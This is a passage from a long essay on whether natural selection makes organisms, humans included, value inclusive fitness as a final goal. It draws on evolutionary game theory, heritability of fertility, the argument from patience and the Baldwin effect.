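The first term is the effect of the animal's own change in behavior. It is zero at τ = 0, because an animal that is already making its best choice loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from it. The second term is the effect of the neighbor's reaction, and it is usually not zero. In the foraging game, an animal that acts as if 12 were 12.3 loses only about 0.02 if its neighbor does not react, but gains 0.38 overall if the neighbor does.

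*What to maximize if you must* proves that in almost every game with smoothly varying choices, some degree of almost any kind of bias, positive or negative, raises an individual's fitness when everyone else wants only fitness and can see the bias. These biases include altruism, spite and concern for status. A population therefore cannot settle into a state where everyone wants only fitness. The proof does not work for games with a few separate options, such as fight or flee, where a small bias may change nothing, but similar results hold in some of those games.

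The bias does not grow without limit, as the same economists explain in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, a companion paper on where evolving goals settle. For fitness of the form *x*ᵢ(α − *bx*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ), where *b* is the harm that one animal's effort does to the other, the bias settles at

*b*²α / (4 + 2*b* − *b*²)

Heifetz and colleagues keep *b* strictly between −1 and 1, but if the animals see each other's goals exactly, the formula also works for the foraging game, where *b* is 1 and α is 12. The bias is then 2.4. Both animals choose 4.8 and get 11.52, compared with the 16 they would get if both wanted only fitness. As with the trees, selection has made everyone worse off. In a game where each animal's effort helps the other, the bias can make both better off. With *b* = −0.5, the bias settles at about 1.1 and raises each animal's fitness from 64 to 66.6.

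### How visible does a goal have to be?

An animal can't see its neighbor's goals directly, but if the two meet often, it can learn how the neighbor behaves and adjust. Their behavior can then approach the outcome they would reach if goals were visible. Emotions may also reveal goals. The economist Robert Frank has argued that emotions are useful partly because they commit people to acts that cold calculation would reject. For example, few people will steal from a man who visibly cares more about revenge than about his own safety.

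Imposters are a problem for this argument. In the foraging game, an animal that looked biased but really wanted only fitness would make its neighbor choose 3, then choose 4.5 itself and get 20.25, which is more than the 18 a truly biased animal gets. If faking were easy, imposters would spread, and neighbors would do better to ignore the signs of bias. Heifetz and colleagues also studied animals that lose fitness when they send a false signal, and lose more the bigger the lie. Some bias still persists. In their foraging-type game, it also persists when animals see each other's goals with some noise, or do not see them at all in a fraction of their meetings.

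The result changes if goals are completely invisible. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied both extremes in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), using games with a limited number of options. When everyone can see everyone else's goals, a stable population must reach the highest fitness that its members could get by all behaving alike. Fitness-maximizers fall short of this in a prisoner's dilemma because they defect against each other, so a mutant can beat them by cooperating with its own kind and defecting against everyone else. When nobody can see anyone's goals, a stable population must behave as fitness-maximizers would, with each individual making its best reply to the others.

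Dekel and colleagues also found that even a little visibility can change which behavior is stable. Suppose two birds each choose between an old feeding site and a new one. They raise one chick each if both choose the old site, three each if both choose the new one, and none if they split up. In a population where every bird goes to the old site, a bird that tried the new one would find nobody there and raise no chicks. But if mutants occasionally recognize each other with certainty, they can go to the new site only on those occasions and gain without risk. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this depends on how clear the signal is. If it reveals almost nothing, the old habit stays stable however often the birds receive it. In the example, going to the new site is better only if the chance of finding the other bird there is above 1 in 4, and a vague hint cannot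 raise a rare mutant's chance that far.

The result for hidden goals supports the idea of a fitness goal, but it is a result about behavior. In the foraging game, an animal compelled to forage at exactly 4 does as well among fitness-maximizers as they do. Selection would not favor the animal that wants fitness unless circumstances changed and the compulsion became a mistake.

### Asking "what if everyone did this?"

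These models pair individuals at random. Animals often deal with relatives instead, and a mutant's relatives often carry the same mutation. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull worked out what selection favors in this case. They assume that individuals cannot see each other's goals, but that the individuals in a pair tend to be alike. The index of assortativity, σ, measures this tendency as the probability that a rare mutant's partner is the same kind of mutant. σ is 0 for strangers who meet at random and 1/2 for full siblings when the trait is inherited.

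Alger and Weibull place no limits on what individuals may want, beyond some technical conditions. They find that selection favors individuals who behave as if they were maximizing

(1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*)

with κ equal to σ. Here π(*x*, *y*) is an individual's fitness when it does *x* and its partner does *y*. So π(*x*, *x*) is the fitness that it would have if its partner did the same as it does. The first term is self-interest. The second asks "what if everyone did this?", and Alger and Weibull compare it to Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules that one could want everybody to follow.

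In the foraging game, two individuals with this goal both choose 12/(3 + κ). Strangers have κ = 0 and choose 4. Siblings have κ = 1/2 and choose about 3.43, which gives each of them a fitness of 17.6 instead of 16. Selection favors this restraint among siblings. Suppose everyone chooses 4 except a rare mutant that chooses 3.5. Half the time its sibling is also a mutant, and it gets 17.5. Otherwise its sibling chooses 4, and it gets 15.75. The mutant averages 16.625, which is more than the 16 that almost everyone else gets, so the mutation spreads.

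An animal that valued its sibling's offspring half as much as its own would behave the same way here. It would maximize π(*x*, *y*) + ½π(*y*, *x*), and two such animals would also choose about 3.43. When choices vary smoothly, the two goals have the same condition for a best choice if both siblings behave alike. The question about everyone's behavior therefore looks like another way of describing inclusive fitness.

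The two feeding sites show that the two goals can lead to different choices. Suppose that the birds are full siblings and that all birds currently use the old site. A bird that values its sibling's chicks at one half takes its sibling's choice as given. Staying is worth 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 to it, and moving is worth nothing because neither bird would raise any chicks, so it stays. For a bird with Alger and Weibull's goal, staying is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 and moving is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, so it moves. Selection favors moving, because carriers of a rare gene for using the new site raise an average of 1.5 chicks, since half the time the sibling has the gene too, and other birds raise one.

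The bird that stays is right about the effects of its own move, since both birds would lose their chicks if it moved and its sibling did not. But it overlooks that a sibling with the same genes will tend to make the same choice for the same reasons. A planner with a fitness goal could correct this by treating its own choice as evidence about its sibling's. So the behavior of an animal that wants inclusive fitness also depends on how it thinks about the choices of animals like itself.

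In *Does Evolution Lead to Maximizing Behavior?*, Laurent Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) extended the analysis to populations living in many small patches, where neighbors tend to be related and offspring may stay nearby. They found no simple goal that individuals would always appear to be maximizing. A gene's success depends on how its copies do over many generations, and what one copy does changes the conditions for later copies in the same patch. Counting the effects of one individual's acts on its relatives' offspring can miss these changes.

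A simple goal reappears if selection is weak, meaning that the trait makes only a small difference to the number of offspring. Individuals then behave as if they cared about their own payoff, what the group would get if everyone did the same, and how well they do compared with their neighbors. The comparison with neighbors matters because of local competition. If an island has room for ten nests, helping a neighbor raise an extra chick also creates a rival for one of those nests, and the chick that loses out may be the helper's own. So selection can favor different amounts of help in two populations with the same relatedness between neighbors, depending on how far the young travel before they breed.

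### What is left of the three readings

The claim that behavior tracks fitness if it raised fitness in past environments still holds almost unchanged, as long as those environments are understood to include other individuals. Growing a trunk raised a plant's fitness compared with the bushes around it, and a plant among trees still does better with a trunk than without one, even though every plant would do better if none had trunks. A behavior can therefore be well adapted without ever having made the population more successful.

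The case for desires for outcomes close to fitness, such as surviving children, also remains strong, and Sotala's argument even predicts such desires. But the work on visible goals suggests that selection may have made some of them stronger than their effect on fitness alone would justify. A parent that flies into a rage when a rival approaches its young will sometimes fight when it should have retreated. But if rivals can tell that it will fight, they may keep away, and the parent may raise more young than one that weighs up every fight calmly. Because the desire works by deterring rivals, more accurate knowledge would not make it useless, whereas it would in Samuelson and Swinkels's model.

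A final goal of inclusive fitness does worst. In Alger and Weibull's model, a population whose members interact with relatives moves away from wanting only one's own offspring, even if members can't see each other's goals. The obvious correction is to add relatives' offspring in proportion to relatedness, but that gives the wrong answer when the birds choose a feeding site. A fitness goal is safest for an animal that hides what it wants, deals mostly with strangers and predicts well, but planners like humans live mostly among relatives and acquaintances who watch them closely.

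None of this makes a fitness goal impossible, and a clever enough planner could avoid some of the difficulty. Heifetz and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to someone who hires a delegate with different preferences. A person who wanted only descendants could keep that goal and send a stubborn lawyer to negotiate. Without a delegate, the same person would have a reason to become stubborn, because being stubborn would lead to more descendants than wanting only descendants.

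## The view that human desires already track fitness, and the evidence from birth rates

The arguments so far mostly assume that human desires track fitness poorly, but some writers disagree. They point out that there are more than eight billion people, far more than any other ape, and argue that the desires that produced this population already track fitness well enough. Critics reply that people openly want things other than fitness, and that many have few children or none.

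### Counting by species

Jacob Cannell argues that human desires already track fitness in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, which measures success by the number of gene copies. By that measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. Cannell doesn't expect every individual to serve fitness, since many members of any species fail to reproduce, and selection requires some individuals to leave fewer descendants than others.

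On this measure, a failure would be a species that became so intelligent that its members satisfied their desires without having young, and its numbers collapsed. Cannell points out that archaeologists have found no trace of such a species, such as ruined cities built by dinosaurs or elephants. Humans have known about contraception for at least 5,000 years and have kept multiplying. Cannell infers that as planning improved, selection adjusted human desires, giving people several overlapping drives to reproduce. Any one drive could then fail in many individuals without endangering the species. Some people, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines, even seem to have wanted something close to fitness itself. If the other drives failed too often, the genes behind that attitude would become more common.

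The missing ruins are weak evidence. They would be stronger evidence if many species had reached human levels of planning and survived, but only one is known to have reached them. Cannell also accepts that humans could not discuss the matter if they had died out at that stage.

Commenters on the post object that selection increases a gene's share of the population, regardless of the population's size. A gene can take over a species while making every member reproduce less, even to the point of extinction. Cannell replies that, by this standard, a gene that took over a population while shrinking it from a million to ten would be a complete success. The objectors accept this, because selection within a species does not guard against extinction. They add that the two measures, a gene's share and the population's size, roughly agree while a species has room to grow but diverge once it has filled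 its niche. Human numbers have been growing for thousands of years, so the large human population is compatible with either measure.

A large population is also weak evidence about desires. Another commenter suggests measuring success by total body mass. Only cattle exceed humans on that measure, and they do so because people breed them for food, which is no evidence that their desires track fitness unusually well. Much of human population growth came from farming and medicine, which people could have developed because they wanted food and healthy children.

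In a broader version of the argument, selection favors anything that lasts or gets copied, including ideas and tools as well as genes. Modern people do not have fifty children each, but humanity may survive for a very long time and spread to other stars, so perhaps it is doing well by this standard. But so is a rock that lasts a billion years, even though it has no desires.

### What people would refuse

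Critics can accept the count and still deny that people have a fitness goal. Suppose a surgeon offered to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanical faculty that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food, and to make up for any loss of attractiveness to mates. A person with a fitness goal would agree, but most people would refuse, and few would refuse because they had estimated how many grandchildren they would lose. A person with a fitness goal would also welcome the chance to die now and have their atoms rearranged into a machine that spread their genes as widely as possible.

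People who love their children can refuse both offers without contradiction, because their love doesn't depend on the children having genomes. If a daughter could move her mind into a computer, her parents would probably go on loving her, and would not think that nearly everything of value had been lost with her DNA. Future technology could therefore separate human aims from genes altogether, since a world of uploaded families might contain everything the parents wanted without any human DNA.

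Defenders of the view reply that this has not happened, and that predicting a failure is not evidence of one. That is fair as a reply about the number of gene copies. But the examples also concern what people want today, and parents who would not mind their child losing her genome already lack a fitness goal. The record of past selection also cannot settle whether uploading would count as a failure. Genes have so far copied themselves only in DNA, so the record fits both the claim that selection favors copies in DNA and the claim that it favors copies in any medium.

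Human desires could track fitness much less closely than they do, since people could be indifferent to their children and relatives. They could also track it much more closely if, for example, men would pay their life savings for the chance to become sperm donors. The critics concede that no small change to human psychology would have greatly increased fitness in the past, because selection would probably have made that change already. Birth rates are one way to check whether this is still true.

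### Are small families a long-run strategy?

People in rich countries have fewer children than they could afford to raise. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioral ecologists have generally assumed that such people do not maximize their fitness, and many early studies of the question were theoretical. Some of these studies explored whether having fewer children might lead to more descendants in later generations. For example, a couple who give their two children a good education and an inheritance might have six grandchildren, three from each child. Another couple might have four children but only four grandchildren, because each child is too poor to raise more than one.

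When resources are scarce, having more children may not always increase a woman's fitness. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used parish records of three generations of Finns from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare, and found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children did.

Hillard Kaplan and colleagues looked for the same trade-off among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1995. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that the men's number of grandchildren rose almost in a straight line with their number of children. If small families were the better strategy, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most grandchildren.

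However, an inherited advantage might take more than two generations to show, and the Albuquerque sample included only men, whom the researchers had recruited opportunistically. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) had better data in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They started with 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and used Swedish registers to trace all their descendants to the end of 2009. By then, nearly all the grandchildren and many of the great-grandchildren had been born.

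The researchers estimated a person's long-run fitness by adding up contributions from each living descendant. For each one, they estimated how many more children someone of the same age and sex, with the same number of children, could expect to have, then multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the person. For example, a granddaughter who could expect 1.6 more children would add 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 to her grandparent's total. A 70-year-old son would add almost nothing, because he is unlikely to have more children and those he already has are counted separately.

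Estimated fitness rose linearly with number of children, all the way up to the largest families. People in the cohort had an average of 1.7 children, so the number that would have maximized fitness was far higher than the number most people had. Estimated fitness had a correlation of 0.84 with number of children and 0.97 with number of grandchildren.

Small families did help descendants in other ways. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more. They also earned more and were much more likely to go to university. Some of these advantages lasted for at least two more generations, and they were greatest in families that were already well off. But the descendants of small families did not make up for their smaller numbers by surviving, marrying or reproducing more.

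The straight line comes from observational data. Couples who had six children may have been healthier than couples who had two, and those with two might not have done as well if they had tried to raise six. Goodman and colleagues found the same pattern among people from richer and poorer backgrounds, so differences in parental wealth probably don't explain it. But their cohort comes from one region of a country with a generous welfare state. Still, the Swedish and American data both count strongly against the idea that small modern families are a long-run fitness strategy.

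Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) explain small families as a mismatch. They argue that people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to limit their families when more children would get in the way, because wealth and status used to lead to more surviving descendants. In a modern economy, schooling raises wages and there are endless goods to buy, so parents can keep investing in themselves and in each child long after it stops adding to their number of descendants. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* also lists a simpler explanation, in which contraception has separated sex from reproduction and selection has not shaped people to choose the best family size. Either way, behavior in rich countries today does not track fitness well, even if the same desires served it well in the past.

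Cannell's argument, which is about the species, may still hold despite this result. One commenter who shares Cannell's view argues that groups with more children will replace groups with few. But this would change human desires only if children inherit whatever made their parents have large families.

### Is family size heritable?

The heritability of a trait is the proportion of its variation in a population that is due to genetic differences. One might expect family size to have a heritability near zero, since selection tends to use up genetic variation in anything that strongly affects reproduction. Collins and Page report that its heritability does seem to have been near zero before birth rates fell. In a study of Danish twins born from 1870 onwards, for example, the heritability of women's family size was close to zero at first and rose to 0.4–0.5 as birth rates were falling.

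This did not require genetic change. When nearly everyone married and few couples could control births, a woman who longed for children and one who did not might both have had seven. With reliable contraception and more freedom to choose, the first might have four and the second none. Kim and Lee (2019) suggest that such psychological differences now have more effect because expectations about family life have loosened.

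In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher used family records to estimate the heritability of the number of children women have. He found that a woman had 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had. Since a woman gets only half her genes from her mother, Fisher doubled this figure to estimate a heritability of about 0.4. Each extra child her grandmother had added 0.11, about half as much, as expected if the effect were genetic. Families also pass on religion, money and habits, which could produce a similar pattern. Twin and adoption studies try to separate these influences, and usually find that genes explain more of the variation in family size than the shared family environment does.

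Estimates of the heritability of fertility in modern populations mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4. An American study found a median heritability of 0.33 for family size, and heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for people's desires, ideals and expectations about having children. The desire for children therefore seems to vary partly because of genetic differences, and selection would need such differences to strengthen it.

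### The expected rise in births

If family size is heritable, the next generation should have larger families on average, because large families supply more of its members. Imagine five women with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 children. The average is 2 children per woman. But of the ten children, one grew up in a family of one, two in a family of two, three in a family of three and four in a family of four, so the average child comes from a family of

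(1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 10 = 3

The difference between 3 and 2 is the selection differential, *S*. In general, *S* equals the variance in family size divided by the mean. Animal breeders use a simple equation to predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *R* is the response to selection and *h*² is the heritability. If women have 2 children on average with a variance of 1.96, *S* is 1.96/2 = 0.98. With a heritability of 0.1, which is lower than most estimates, *R* is 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.1 child per generation. If *S* and the heritability stayed the same, a population averaging 1.6 children would need five generations, or about 150 years, to reach the 2.1 that keeps its size steady. With a heritability of 0.3, it would need fewer than two generations.

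This is extremely fast by evolutionary standards. The calculation gives such a fast result because it assumes that many genetic variants already affect family size and that selection only has to make some of them more common.

The equation predicts what selection alone would do, and researchers have sometimes observed a response. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes work by Emmanuel Milot and colleagues on a Canadian population in which couples did not limit family size. Over 140 years, women's age at first birth fell by about three years in response to selection. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population* (Pelletier, Pigeon and colleagues, 2017), which Milot co-wrote, uses detailed family records to show that such changes can affect population growth. Average age at first birth explained 15.9% of the variation in how much individuals contributed to growth over 108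 years, and at least 6.1% was due to genes.

In a population that doesn't limit births, women who mature or marry younger tend to have larger families, however many children they want. Earlier births therefore don't show that women wanted children more. Milot's result is good evidence that selection can change human reproduction within a few generations, but little evidence about human goals.

### What could cancel the rise

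Culture can easily outweigh a change of 0.1 child per generation. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* covers another population over 350 years and up to twelve generations. Having children early was associated with higher fitness, and the two were strongly linked genetically, yet the age at first birth stayed fairly high throughout. Couples could not afford to marry until their mid- to late twenties, which may have canceled the effect of selection.

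A group with large families can also lose its children to other ways of life. Suppose couples in a religious community have four children each, but only 40% of the children stay and have large families themselves. Each couple then has 1.6 successors, fewer than the two needed to replace them, so the community shrinks despite its high birth rate. The same applies to any inherited tendency that most children don't act on.

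Findings differ on whether children's family sizes are becoming more like their parents'. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, describe the resemblance as substantial and growing. But in France, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, the resemblance roughly halved between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s, after allowing for social background. If genetic differences explain part of the resemblance, a weaker resemblance could mean a slower response to selection.

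Heritability describes one population at one time. It can also change, as it did in Denmark, and the genes that affect family size may differ between countries. A new technology or social custom could change which genes matter, so selection might favor one set of variants for a few generations and then another. If a future drug made childbirth painless, a fear of childbirth would stop reducing family size, and selection would no longer act on that fear in the same way.

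### Forecasts and recent birth rates

The United Nations method that Collins and Page started from assumes that after a country's birth rate has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that average with the response to selection. They used a heritability of 0.3, a generation of 30 years and a Poisson distribution of family sizes. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so *S* is always 1. Once a country has completed its fall in births, the model therefore adds 0.3 child per generation, or 0.05 every five years. By the end of the century this makes a considerable difference:

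| Median forecast | Without selection | With selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children per woman, world, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

The model does not allow for new influences that would lower births further. *How Long Will Population Fall?* points out that the model assumes birth rates will soon stop falling, close to the replacement level, and contrasts it with studies that warn of a fall far below replacement. Collins and Page mention several developments that could upset their forecast, including new reproductive technology and virtual reality so attractive that people spend less time together.

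Kolk and colleagues included cultural change in their model. People acquire lifestyles partly from their parents and partly from others, and some lifestyles go with having fewer children. When a new low-fertility lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly and births fall. Births then recover as people who still have large families make up more of each generation. But if new lifestyles keep appearing fast enough, each recovery is followed by another fall, and birth rates can stay low. Selection in the model keeps favoring people who resist the existing lifestyles, but those people may not resist the next one.

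Birth rates since these models appeared look more like the second possibility. In 2013, Jason Collins and Oliver Richards argued in *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population* that birth rates would usually recover to above replacement within a few generations of a shock. In the abstract, quoted in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, they proposed that a recent rise in developed countries was the start of this recovery. Instead, birth rates in most of those countries fell again, and South Korean women now have fewer than one child each on average. Geruso and Spears (2023) report that population scientists expect the world's population to start shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today.

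These falls show that the optimism of 2013 was premature, but they are poor evidence against selection. Even with a heritability of 0.3, selection is expected to add only 0.1 child in ten years, and with a heritability of 0.1, about 0.03. A small rise in the age at marriage could hide either increase. A better test would compare people whose genes predict larger families with people of the same country and generation whose genes predict smaller ones, since new customs and high housing costs would affect both groups.

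### Selection for wanting children and selection for other things

A rise in births would bring human goals closer to fitness only if it came from changes in what people want. Collins and Page treat family size as the result of many traits, including the wish for children, conscientiousness, the ability to earn enough to attract a mate, and bodily health. Their model needs only the heritability of family size, so it works the same way whichever trait is responsible. For the evolution of goals, it matters a great deal:

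| Heritable difference | How it could lead to more children | Effect on what people want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stronger wish for children | The couple decides to have a third | Brings desires closer to fitness |
| More impulsiveness | The couple forgets contraception | Little or none |
| Less interest in long schooling | The first birth comes earlier | Weakens a competing desire |
| Better reproductive health | Conception is easier | None |

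Much of the direct evidence concerns traits other than the wish for children. In the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American project, genes linked to having more children were also linked to earlier first births, shorter height, and lower cholesterol and blood pressure. *The Biodemography of Fertility* reports that the researchers therefore expected later generations of women to be shorter, which would not be a change in goals.

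Schooling also affects how strongly selection acts on the age at which women have their first child. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, published in 2025, measured how lifetime reproduction fell as that age rose. Among women with only primary education, a delay of one standard deviation was associated with a drop in lifetime children equal to about 30% of the average number. Among women with tertiary education, the drop was about 14%. So the effect on fitness of an inherited tendency to start a family early could depend on how long women stay in school, and governments can change schooling much faster than selection can change the tendency.

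Medicine may make people's reproductive success depend more on wanting children and less on being physically able to have them. *Current global status of male reproductive health* warns that assisted conception may keep genes for poor fertility in the population. A couple who go through years of treatment to have a child also pass on whatever inherited dispositions made them persist. If enough couples do this, selection on physical fertility will weaken, while selection for a strong wish for children will continue.

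The breeder's equation can estimate how much of a rise in births might come from women wanting more children. Suppose, with invented figures, that the number of children women want has a variance of 1 and a heritability of 0.4, and that each extra child wanted leads to 0.3 more births. Women who want more children then supply more of the next generation, and with an average of 2 births, the selection differential for the number wanted is 0.3 × 1 / 2 = 0.15. The number wanted would rise by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 per generation, adding 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018 births. That is less than a fifth of the total rise of 0.098 in the earlier example, and other traits would account for the rest.

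Even the 0.06 may not reflect a growing wish for descendants. Surveys record how many children people want, so someone who wants four because they enjoy babies gives the same answer as someone who wants four to carry on the family line.

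## Whether selection can tell wanting fitness from pursuing it as a means

Selection acts on what animals want only through what they do. Two planners that behave alike in every situation they meet are therefore equally fit, even if one wants inclusive fitness for its own sake and the other pursues it only as a means to something else.

Suppose a farmer wants as many descendants as possible, while a neighbor wants to build a temple that will take 500 years. The neighbor can't finish it alone, and so raises many children, teaches them to build and buys land to feed them. The two families may grow equally fast. If a mutation made the neighbor's heirs want descendants as an end rather than as a means to the temple, they would behave as before, so selection would neither favor the mutation nor remove it. A fitness goal is one of several final goals that lead to this behavior, and all of them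 are equally fit.

This is a problem for the view that continued selection would produce a fitness goal. That view assumes that any other final goal would sometimes lead a planner to choose an act it expected to lower its fitness. If many other goals never do this, selection could stop at any of them.

### The argument from patience

Some writers on humanity's long-term future argue that nearly every planner with a long-range goal is in the neighbor's position. Whatever the planner wants, it will get more of it by surviving, gathering resources, defending itself and leaving successors. A planner that wants a universe full of happy people can't begin by making people happy while a rival fills the universe with copies of itself. It has to expand too, or organize others to stop the rival, and spend its resources on happiness later.

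On this account, selection favors patience, whatever patient planners ultimately want. Patient investors end up richer than those who spend their returns, and people who care about the future may have more children as a way of influencing it. After a thousand years, the most influential people would be the successors of those who had cared what would happen in a thousand years, and goals that end with a person's own life would fade away.

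The same writers explain that animals don't look like this because they rarely reason backwards from a distant result to what they should do now. Selection therefore gave them desires that lead to offspring even when animals act on them short-sightedly.

The argument also applies to Bostrom's expectation that fitness-maximizers would displace agents that spend resources on art and friendship. A patient art lover could put off the art until the competition was over. In one thought experiment, two civilizations race to settle the galaxies. One cares only about spreading. The other wants happy societies, but sends out self-copying probes that are nearly as fast, with instructions to build those societies once nobody can claim any more territory. The instructions add perhaps a billionth to the probes' data and slow them by perhaps a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, they fall behind the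 rival's probes by a hundredth of a light-year, which matters less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

The probes would run out of galaxies to reach long before that handicap mattered, because cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies away and only those within a few billion light-years are reachable. If they had unlimited room, even that handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones.

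*On Evolved Values* takes the opposite position, that "we will mainly value reproduction" unless a strong civilization-wide government stops or nearly stops evolution. The two sides could agree about how successful descendants would behave during the race, but they disagree about whether those descendants would have to value reproduction for its own sake.

### Where pursuing fitness as a means costs fitness

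The argument is about a planner that is patient, can postpone what it wants, makes no mistakes and has successors who share its goal. Real animals fall short in all of these respects, and selection continues wherever falling short leaves them with fewer descendants.

Patience can be modeled simply. Suppose that a family's resources grow by a factor *g* each generation if it reinvests them, and that its members count a result one generation later at δ times its present value. If spending twice as much achieves twice as much, waiting is worthwhile when

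δ*g* > 1

With *g* = 1.1, a family with δ = 0.95 keeps investing, because 0.95 × 1.1 is 1.045. A family with δ = 0.9 gets only 0.99, so it spends everything now and stops growing. Selection removes the second family but does not distinguish a δ of 0.95 from a δ of 1. If growth slowed to 2% per generation, a family with δ = 0.95 would stop investing too. As room for growth runs out, selection can therefore remove all but the more patient families, but it still does not distinguish between goals that are patient enough to keep a family investing.

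Even patient people usually want some of what they value right away. A family that devotes 1% of its resources to the temple each generation falls behind a family that reinvests everything by about 1% per generation, and an advantage of that size was enough to spread a fitness goal in the earlier example. Mortality makes postponement harder still, because someone who wants to paint has to do it while alive, whereas a probe can carry its instructions for billions of years. Selection therefore keeps working against goals that only the person can fulfill, and is much weaker against goals that can wait for heirs. If settled territory always needed defending, as a critic of the space argument suggests it might, there would never be a safe time for people to stop competing and use their resources for other goals.

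The temple-builder can also make mistakes that the farmer avoids, because he has to realize in each relevant decision that children will help the temple, whereas the farmer already wants them. If these mistakes left temple-builders with 0.1% fewer descendants per generation, a fitness goal would need about 13,800 generations, or 345,000 years, to spread from one person in a million to half the population. Better planners would make fewer of these mistakes, so a fitness goal would give them less of an advantage. Selection against the mistakes also wouldn't favor a fitness goal in particular, because wanting children as well as a temple would prevent most of them, and a fitness goal requires some long chains of reasoning of its own.

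For humans, the largest loss probably comes from heirs who want something else, since children take on their parents' values very imperfectly. Suppose that raising a child takes 12 years of work away from the temple, and that a child who shares the goal later contributes 30 years. Having the child helps the temple only if the chance that it will share the goal is above 40%. Below that, the temple-builder gets more done by working alone or by recruiting other people's children, as a celibate religious order does. The farmer has no such reason to stop at a small family.

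However, imperfect inheritance also protects the temple goal from selection. If few of the builder's children inherit the goal, having fewer children does little to make it rarer, and recruitment can replace what is lost. The space argument avoids this problem by assuming that computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, but animals have no comparable way to preserve the goals they pass on.

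### How learning can guide selection

In the temple-builder's case, reasoning makes up for a goal that would lower fitness if the builder pursued it short-sightedly. Learning can similarly make up for imperfect inborn behavior, and biologists have long debated how this affects selection. In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that animals able to learn a useful behavior would survive long enough for selection to make the behavior inborn. In this process, now called the Baldwin effect, nothing the animals learn passes into their genes.

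Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) demonstrated the idea with simulated organisms that have 20 genes, each controlling one possible connection in a small neural network. A gene can make its connection present, make it absent, or leave it undecided. Only one of the roughly one million combinations of connections is useful. A network with 19 correct connections is no better than one with none, so without learning, selection can't favor networks that are closer to the right combination.

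An organism with undecided genes tries random settings for the connections those genes control, up to 1,000 times in its life, and stops if it finds the good combination. The population has 1,000 organisms. At the start, each gene has a one-half chance of being undecided, a quarter chance of being correct and a quarter chance of being wrong. A single wrong gene makes success impossible, so only about three of the first 1,000 organisms have any chance of finding the combination.

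Organisms that find it early leave more offspring. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, give the formula for fitness as

*w* = 1 + 19 × (trials remaining) / 1,000

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with the good network has a fitness of 20. For organisms with no wrong genes, the formula implies these averages:

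| Undecided genes | Average fitness | Gain from making one of them correct at birth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 48% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 19.96 | 0.2% |

Learning thus turns an isolated peak into a hill, because organisms partway there already do better than those further off. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that, in the simulation, selection has removed the wrong genes after about 20 generations, but about 45% of genes remain undecided and that share doesn't seem to change afterwards.

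Hinton and Nowlan's explanation is that an organism can learn the last few connections in a few trials, so selection to specify them genetically is very weak. The last two rows of the table support this. But 45% of 20 genes is nine, and an organism with nine undecided genes would still gain about 31% from having one of them correct at birth, so weak selection can't be the whole explanation at that point. The simulation also has no mutation, so once every organism has an undecided gene at some position, no correct gene is left there for selection to favor.

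Santos and colleagues also dispute how much learning helped. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. When Santos and colleagues ran it with 1,000 organisms that could not learn, the good combination took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. With 100,000 organisms, it took over in 28 generations on average. Even so, the larger population tests only 100,000 combinations per generation, while Hinton and Nowlan's 1,000 learners could make up to a million guesses. The original settings also favored learning, because each organism had 1,000 tries and ten undecided genes have only 1,024 possible settings. With 30 genes and the same number of tries, learners would need more than 1,000 generations. So learning can guide selection to a peak, but it isn't always necessary. Santos and colleagues also point out that the Baldwin effect still lacks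 convincing evidence from nature.

### How learning can hide differences from selection

Learning can also let animals with worse genes catch up. Mayley named this the hiding effect in 1997, as Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2006) explain in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*. They derived a simple condition for when learning guides selection more strongly and when it hides differences from it. Let *f*(*x*) be the fitness of an animal with inherited trait *x* if it cannot learn, and *f*ₗ(*x*) its fitness if it can. Learning strengthens selection where the ratio

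*f*ₗ(*x*) / *f*(*x*)

rises as *x* improves, and weakens selection where the ratio falls.

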